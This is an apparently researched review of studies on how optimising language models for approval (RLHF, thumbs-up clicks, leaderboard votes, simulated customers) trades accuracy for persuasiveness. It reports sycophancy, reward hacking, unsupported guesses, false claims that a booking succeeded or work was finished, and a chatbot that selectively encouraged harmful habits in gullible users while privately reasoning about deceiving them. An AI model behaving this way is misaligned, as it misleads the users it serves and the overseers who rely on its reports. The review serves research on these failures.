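Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems in the question-answering experiments that the original paper doesn't mention (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025).

The reward models never saw the passage. They scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, so they couldn't check the argument against the text. The language model also saw very little of the passage during training, because the code cut the input to 482 tokens and the passages were about ten times that long. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and in about 86% to 88% of cases it judged that they didn't.

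The model could therefore do little more than guess on most of its training questions, and it could not abstain because the task required it to pick an answer and defend it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The proxy reward still rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper.

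They then fixed the setup for the version with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the language model write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When the reward model could compare arguments with the passage, and the language model could find the right answer, optimising for the reward made the language model more accurate.

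According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters often can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a rater with three minutes is not so different from one without the passage. Wen and colleagues also note that the votes and ratings developers collect often come from people who spend about a minute on an answer. It is a much weaker defence of cutting the passage for the language model, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the text from the model that answers. The control that rewarded true correctness would not have exposed either problem, because its reward came from the answer key and didn't depend on anyone reading the passage.

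The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, the human part of the study, or the version with the task-specific reward. When they put the missing-passage problems back but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the reward hacking had gone. This definition of reward hacking is narrow, because a model whose accuracy stays flat may still become more convincing to people, which only human raters could have tested.

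For programming, they point out that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could lead a model to write dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. The programming reward was only a rule based on two easy tests, so this part of the experiment shows what happens when a developer copies raters' habits into a reward, but doesn't test a reward learned from their ratings.

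Despite these criticisms, the question-answering results show that if a model has to guess and its reward can't detect guessing, training can make the guesses more persuasive to people who are short of time. The raters made real mistakes even though they had the passage. This is close to the situation in the theorem, with an unread passage in place of a missing error message. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading by default, and the missing text probably accounts for much of the effect's size.

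### AI judges and AI-assisted raters

Both models in the 2024 experiment are small and old by 2026 standards. None of the later studies discussed here trained a stronger model and repeated the test with timed human raters. The closest study uses an AI judge instead of people.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

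Other judges made the same mistakes. Zhou showed the answers to models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and all three accepted 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44% before training. Adding more judges gives limited protection if they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut its false positive rate from 72% to about 1%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. It usually could with school maths, but a rater with three minutes and a 3,700-word passage often can't.

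Zhou's analysis also gives some idea of what to expect from stronger models. The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are right can be written as:

gap = (share wrong × false positive rate) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has less room to appear better than it is. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, its accuracy before this training was 84%, and the gap afterwards was only about 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Users of an accurate model will see fewer wrong answers, but each one may still be hard to spot.

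Another possible remedy is to give human raters an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance. The AI was more accurate than people when it was confident, but less accurate when it wasn't. So it makes sense to leave the cases it is confident about to the AI and send the rest to people, provided they still use their own judgement.

The evidence on whether assistance helps raters catch an AI's errors is discouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks in six fields. With the kinds of assistance they tested, raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy went up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it hard to help people who can see the output of an AI that is usually right. A developer who measured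 only overall accuracy could conclude that assistance had improved the ratings, even though more of the AI's errors were getting past the raters and into the training data.

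## Thumbs-up data and public votes: the withdrawn GPT-4o update and Arena

Paid raters have instructions and time set aside for judging, but ChatGPT users who click a thumbs-up and visitors who vote on a public leaderboard usually have neither. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' clicks. In the same month, the operators of the leaderboard now called Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that the model it had entered was customised to please voters.

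### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Approval also helped decide which version users got. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

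According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and it set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no sycophancy test that could have confirmed or refuted this impression, and the company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

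Complaints began right away. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. They also report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose gains in maths, science and coding.

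### What the clicks changed

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary reward / user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
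|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Neither reply has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to excessive focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that internal teams came to a similar conclusion. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts compares the update with a version trained without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks and how much from the other changes.

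Approval rose as the model became less candid, but only the approval was measured. The evidence on candour consists of testers' impressions, users' examples and OpenAI's own judgement. The approval was also short-lived, perhaps because people enjoy one flattering reply but tire of many, or because the people who complained were not the ones who had given a thumbs-up.

The case mainly concerned flattery, and OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts whether the update made up more facts. OpenAI called the replies "disingenuous", which suggests that the model had a less favourable assessment and withheld it, but offered no evidence that it did. The soggy cereal reply is therefore hard to place on the four-step scale of concealment. The same weakness in the review could have let through an update that users liked but that invented more facts, because at the time OpenAI used its tests for hallucination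 and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't promise to stop rewarding models for users' ratings. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about false answers that users never discover.

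GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

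Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, before taking its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the visitor sees the names count towards the rankings. This prevents voters from favouring a brand, but doesn't help them tell whether an answer is true.

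Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It reports the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

lead of A over B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78, and the base-10 logarithm of that is 0.25. Multiplying by 400 gives A a lead of 100 points. If B also beats a third model, C, in 64 of 100 votes, A should lead C by 200 points and so beat it about 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. With many models the leads won't add up exactly, so Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

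Voters often favour long or heavily formatted answers, and Arena tries to correct for this with style control. It adds a term to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here r is a model's rating on the formula's original scale, and β measures how much a feature such as length helps an answer win. Arena estimates β and the ratings together. If long answers win more often than the models' quality would explain, β rises and wordy models lose part of their lead.

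Style control can't detect a false answer that is short and plainly formatted. It also corrects only the published rating, so a developer who trains a model on the votes would still be training it on voters' taste for style.

### Maverick and the private variants

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena leaderboard in April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes users' confusion at the ranking, since they didn't find the model better than those ranked below it. One likely reason is that voters had seen a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version voters saw was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, said it would add the public version, and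 updated its policies.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release. They argue that private testing lets a developer try many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

Part of the advantage is luck. If 27 variants were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

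Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from noise. Arena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, which gradually removes the effect of a lucky initial score. Arena estimated the gain from publishing only the best score at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

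Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. It also said that any developer could test several variants. When a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

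Testing several versions can also help a developer find one that voters really do prefer, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and got ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be luck, but a developer could expect to gain more from choosing among 27 versions than from choosing between two. Arena says that helping developers find their best models is good. That is right if voters can recognise the best model, which is doubtful when quality depends on facts they don't check.

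Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, each on a different mixture of data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They then tested each copy's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
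| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on Arena's prompts, while its exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI judge on a fixed set of prompts is not the same as real voters. The model was also trained to imitate examples from Arena, not rewarded for winning votes. So the experiment shows that training on leaderboard data can improve a model's answers to similar prompts without improving its general knowledge, but it doesn't show that votes make a model less truthful.

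### Citations that don't support the claim

Votes on answers from models that search the web give better evidence of what voters reward. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of these answers. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in style control, to see which features were associated with winning.

Answers with more citations did better, with a coefficient of 0.209, as did longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334. In an otherwise even contest, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 55% for citations and about 58% for length.

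The researchers then examined about 800 conversations more closely. They had an AI system split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each one, and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. These are the coefficients for the number of each:

| Type of citation | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant | 0.27 |
| Contradicting | No significant effect |

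Irrelevant citations correlated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones did. An irrelevant page is also easier to find, since it only has to be on roughly the right topic. Training a model on such votes would therefore do little to favour pages that support the claim.

Miroyan and colleagues say that the evidence is only a correlation. Thorough answers tend to contain more claims and more citations of every kind, so voters may have been responding to the thoroughness. A claim can also be true if the cited page doesn't support it. The lack of a significant effect for contradicting citations doesn't show that voters ignored them, because there may have been too few of these citations to measure the effect.

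Voters did better in another of the study's experiments, where they recognised some of the benefits of web search without seeing the sources. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without search, and turned off citations so that they couldn't sway voters. Voters had no clear preference overall, but they favoured the version with search when the question asked for a fact (p = 0.012).

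When a model has little basis for a claim and cites an irrelevant page to support it, the answer belongs on the third step of the scale, a guess backed by false support. Miroyan and colleagues found that models sometimes invented a connection between the claim and the source. Users could discover this by reading the linked page, but they had no such way to discover the missing error message in Lang and colleagues' example.

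### Scoring facts alongside votes

In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. A team of AI agents searches the web and estimates the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual part of the comparison. Votes count for 75% of the combined ranking and factual accuracy for 25%.

Arena has labelled more than two million claims. In ordinary text conversations, the average answer contained five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the real share lower.

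Models that people liked more were only slightly more factual. Most of the top-voted models lost points as Arena gave factual accuracy more weight, though OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models tended to rise or stay level. According to Arena, votes and accuracy diverge because refusals contain no false claims but get few votes, and because long answers can win votes by seeming comprehensive even when they contain errors. This is evidence that public approval is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that voters prefer false answers as such.

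Abstaining also fares better under the new ranking than under votes alone. When only one of two answers makes checkable claims, the factual part of the comparison is a tie if those claims are true and a loss for that answer if they are false, so a guess can never beat "I don't know" on that part.

It can still win overall. Suppose, as in the made-up example of the dissertation title, that 82% of voters prefer a guess to "I don't know", and that every guess is wrong. If two models met only in this way, the one that guessed would have a combined win rate of:

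0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 0% = 61.5%

Abstaining would score higher than a wrong guess only if fewer than two-thirds of voters preferred the guess. This doesn't predict how a cautious model would rank, because real rankings also include questions that both models can answer. But a 25% weight on facts may not be enough for abstaining to score higher when voters strongly dislike it.

Visitors also have to switch this ranking on. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the standard ranking still uses votes alone. Arena argues that votes should keep a large role because a model that never claimed anything would avoid every error but be useless.

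Web searches also can't check a claim such as "I ran all tests and they passed", which has to be checked against the record of what the model did. In June 2026, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. It drew on users' approval, praise and complaints, and on technical measures such as whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena noticed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice this may still click approve. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists another measure from October, the Alignment Index, which covers false attribution, deceptive claims of completion and unauthorised actions.

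### Votes as training data

Arena's votes can shape models as well as rank them. Arena says it shares de-identified conversations with developers working to improve AI, and it sells them evaluations based on human feedback. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from the leaderboard. In October 2026, Arena reported using five million votes to train image-generation models, one of which reached second place on its own image-generation leaderboard.

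In that project, Arena combined the votes with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. A language model developer could similarly add a reward for factual accuracy, but would have to choose its weight. If the weight were too low, a popular guess could still receive a higher reward than an honest "I don't know", as in the combined ranking.

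## Simulated customers and voters: what models say when the truth is unknown

Arena can estimate whether a model's claim is true, but its votes don't show what information the model had when it made the claim. In a simulation, researchers decide what information the model gets, and a second language model plays the customer, voter or user whose approval serves as the reward. Researchers trained small models this way in three experiments from 2024 and 2025. One of them directly tests what a model claims when it doesn't have the answer.

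### A feature that the product list leaves out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping chatbot that helps customers choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks for one feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave. The chatbot sees a list of eight features for each product. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, with the requested feature listed for the cheapest product as present, absent or "not specified". They varied the cheapest product's listing because a customer would be happiest to hear that this product had the feature. Another language model then classified each reply about the feature as yes, no or uncertain.

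These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF:

| Feature of the cheapest product | Said yes | Uncertain | Said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the list didn't specify the feature, the only supported answer was that the chatbot didn't know. It instead gave a definite answer 38% of the time before RLHF and 90% afterwards, and nearly all of these answers told the customer what they wanted to hear. An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed similarly, with unsupported yeses rising from 22.3% to 79.1%.

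In the microwave example, options A ($471) and C ($566) had the button, and the list didn't specify whether option B ($377) did. Before RLHF, the chatbot correctly listed A and C as having the button and B as unclear, though it wrongly recommended C as the cheaper of the two. After RLHF, it listed all three as having the button and recommended B.

The later reply is an undisclosed guess, the second step on the scale of concealment. The evidence is unusually good, because the team wrote the product list and knew that it didn't contain the answer. Some replies were subtler. When a customer asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the trained chatbot recommended the cheapest one, saying it "may meet your requirement". This was literally true, but the chatbot didn't mention that a slightly more expensive model definitely had the filter.

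When the chatbot says yes about an absent feature, it is contradicting its own information, not guessing. These false claims rose by 56 percentage points, compared with 64 for unspecified features. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than either increase. Training seems mainly to have taught the model to say yes, whatever was on the list.

### The Bullshit Index

The title of the paper comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to contradict it. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the Bullshit Index (BI), by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

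BI = 1 − |r|

r = (average p when it says yes − average p when it says no) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the model's belief, measured as the probability it gives to "yes" when asked separately whether the product has the feature. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of claims that are "yes". The correlation r runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 that four microwaves have the button, which makes σ about 0.316. The index then depends on what it tells the customer:

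| Claims about the four microwaves | Average p for yes | Average p for no | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| No, no, yes, yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.95 | 0.05 |

The first model is sincere and the third lies every time, but both score 0.05 because their claims depend strongly on their beliefs. A low index is therefore reassuring only if r is positive.

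RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The measure of belief is fairly crude, though. The belief question allowed only yes or no, so a model's lack of knowledge could show up only as a probability near one half. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and researchers can also look for signs of not knowing in a network's internal activity. The index also has no value for a model that always says yes, because there are no "no" answers to average. The simple count of unsupported yeses avoids both problems and is the stronger result.

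In the paper, an AI judge also counts four kinds of misleading language, including literally true statements that mislead and claims without evidence. All four became more common after RLHF, by 26.8% to 57.8% on the shopping task but by less than 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These counts deserve less weight than the tallies of whether a chatbot said yes, no or "not specified", which is much easier to judge. When people labelled a sample of replies for misleading language, they barely agreed with one another, with scores of 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

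### Why a false yes won approval

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained these chatbots using a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer. It compared two conversations and picked the one with better service, making 10,000 such choices for the shopping task. In the RLHF version, it chose at the end of the conversation, before learning whether the product had the feature.

That timing can reward a false yes. The team scored a customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose that half of microwaves with an unspecified quick-start feature turn out to have the button. With the prices in the example:

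| What the chatbot says about option B | What the customer buys | Score the customer expects | Average score the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | A, for $471 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It has the button | B, for $377 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The honest answer scores 0.90 on average. Half the time A is the cheapest suitable product, which scores 1, and the other half it is needlessly expensive, which scores 0.80 (377/471). The false yes looks slightly better than the honest answer at the end of the chat but turns out much worse.

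*RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the customer before asking for a rating, because the chatbot can raise the customer's expectations but can't change whether the microwave has a button.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 real people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. One version was trained on ratings given at the end of the chat and the other on ratings given after the outcome.

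| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is important evidence that the approval isn't limited to the simulated customer. But the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and participants had no other way to look up the features. The study also didn't include the chatbot as it was before either kind of training. The remedy only works if an outcome exposes the false claim, as when a buyer unpacks a microwave.

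### Winning sales, votes and likes

A shop that trained a sales model would probably reward it for making sales rather than for satisfying customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of competition in three settings: models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

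For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they would buy, vote for or like. GPT-4o-mini played the whole audience from short character sketches, some of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience picked. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

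The paper's summary compares a 6.3% gain in sales from the first training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. Its figures for votes and disinformation in elections come from two different models. The table below shows each model's gains and harms together, using text feedback throughout. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

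| Task and problem | Model | Win rate | Texts with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

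The problem became more common in five of the six rows. In the sixth, Llama's posts got more likes and contained fewer unsupported numbers.

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The test used 1,024 products, so the 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49. El and Zou report this as a rise of 188.6%, which is correct but sounds larger than an increase of 3.1 percentage points.

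"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a text included numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. An article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote 80. This check is useful for studying undisclosed guesses, but it would miss false claims that aren't quantitative. The test for the pitches was different and was based on American consumer law. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

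El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation in sales still rose on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and only one of the four combinations of model and training method increased disinformation on social media. The link between winning and making up numbers therefore depends heavily on the simulated audience.

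Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The statistical test treated the comparisons as independent, although they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 indicates. The study also didn't measure whether the pitches misled anyone. A pitch could have won because it was livelier. El and Zou note that real users might punish invented facts because they can draw on outside knowledge.

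### Misleading only the users who reward it

An audience that votes as a group rewards whatever works on most of its members, but a chatbot that talks to one user at a time can learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In most of their settings, a copy of the same model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down.

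In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as tickets to the musical *Hamilton*, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. This closely resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error. Over training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway. Saying that the booking had succeeded is a false claim of completed work, which belongs on the third step of the scale.

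In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Williams and colleagues made most users reward sensible advice and a small minority reward encouragement of the harmful habit. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

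In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles didn't mention gullibility and differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot still learned to encourage the users who liked red. When nothing distinguished the users at the start, it tried to work out their type from the conversation and made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% with those who didn't.

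This selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot misled every user in a 2% minority and nobody else, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing the problem. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the therapist chatbot trained with the 2% minority from the original model.

Some of the safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried made the problem harder to see. They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the booking chatbot from claiming false successes. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, and the filter often let those conversations through. Adding standard safety training improved scores on safety tests but did not greatly reduce the harmful advice.

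When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapist chatbot write out private reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described steering or deceiving the user for their own benefit. This comes closer to the fourth step, concealment chosen to mislead, than anything in the shopping experiment. But they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

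The 2% result is about harmful encouragement, not factual guesses. No experiment here shows a model learning to hide its guesses only from users who don't check them, although the same kind of reward could in principle teach that.

### From simulated audiences to real products

The trained models in all three experiments had nine billion parameters or fewer in the main tests, though Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion. The researchers also designed the tasks to encourage this behaviour. The booking tool consistently failed, and the shopping chatbot's reward came only from a customer who couldn't check the features. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

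No developer has said that it trains a general-purpose chatbot on sales or votes alone. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o was one of several rewards. Companion chatbots are a closer match. Williams and colleagues cite public accounts of two companies, Chai Research and Replika, that optimised theirs for some form of user feedback. Developers can also restrict what customers do with their models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

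Two studies differ on whether a commercial reward makes models less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gains in bargaining made it more deceptive, although the reward did not refer to deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training small open models to favour the company they worked for did not significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. The second study used few models and modest amounts of training. Neither study rewarded models for customer approval, so both bear only indirectly on the shopping result.

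The second study also tests much newer models. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts a model as a customer-service agent whose company would prefer not to pay a refund or provide another remedy. Before each conversation, the model has to show that it knows what the customer is entitled to, so ignorance can't explain a later denial. The instructions then give it a business reason to refuse but don't tell it to lie.

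Among 18 models, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of cases. So a conflict of interest doesn't make every model dishonest, and the behaviour of small models from 2024 doesn't reliably predict how any particular product will behave. But in this test the model knows the answer, as in the "absent" row of the shopping experiment. A model could pass it and still say yes when a feature is not specified.

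*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a broader objection to simulated deception. It discusses an earlier test in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of an insider tip. The paper argues that the researchers had supplied the role and the goal, so the test couldn't show that an intention to deceive originated in the model. The same objection applies to a chatbot given the role of a shop assistant. It matters less for the main finding of Liang and colleagues, that the chatbot's unsupported yeses rose from 21% to 85% after RLHF. The chatbot had the same role before and after, so the role can't explain the increase.

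## Tests that pay for guessing: the argument of Kalai and colleagues

The chatbot in the shopping experiment learned to say yes because a simulated customer liked the answer. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, can reward guessing without any customer or rater. Kalai and colleagues made this case in a September 2025 paper, which they revised for *Nature* in 2026. They argue that pretraining gives a model a tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, and that most benchmarks give developers little reason to remove it.

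For the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked newer models what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund. One correct answer was "Production Guild of Great Britain", and "I don't know" would also have been true.

### Why writing is harder than judging

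The first half of the argument starts with the task of judging whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of mistakes, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

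Theorem 1 in the *Nature* version links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures calibration at a single point. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts that it rates above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

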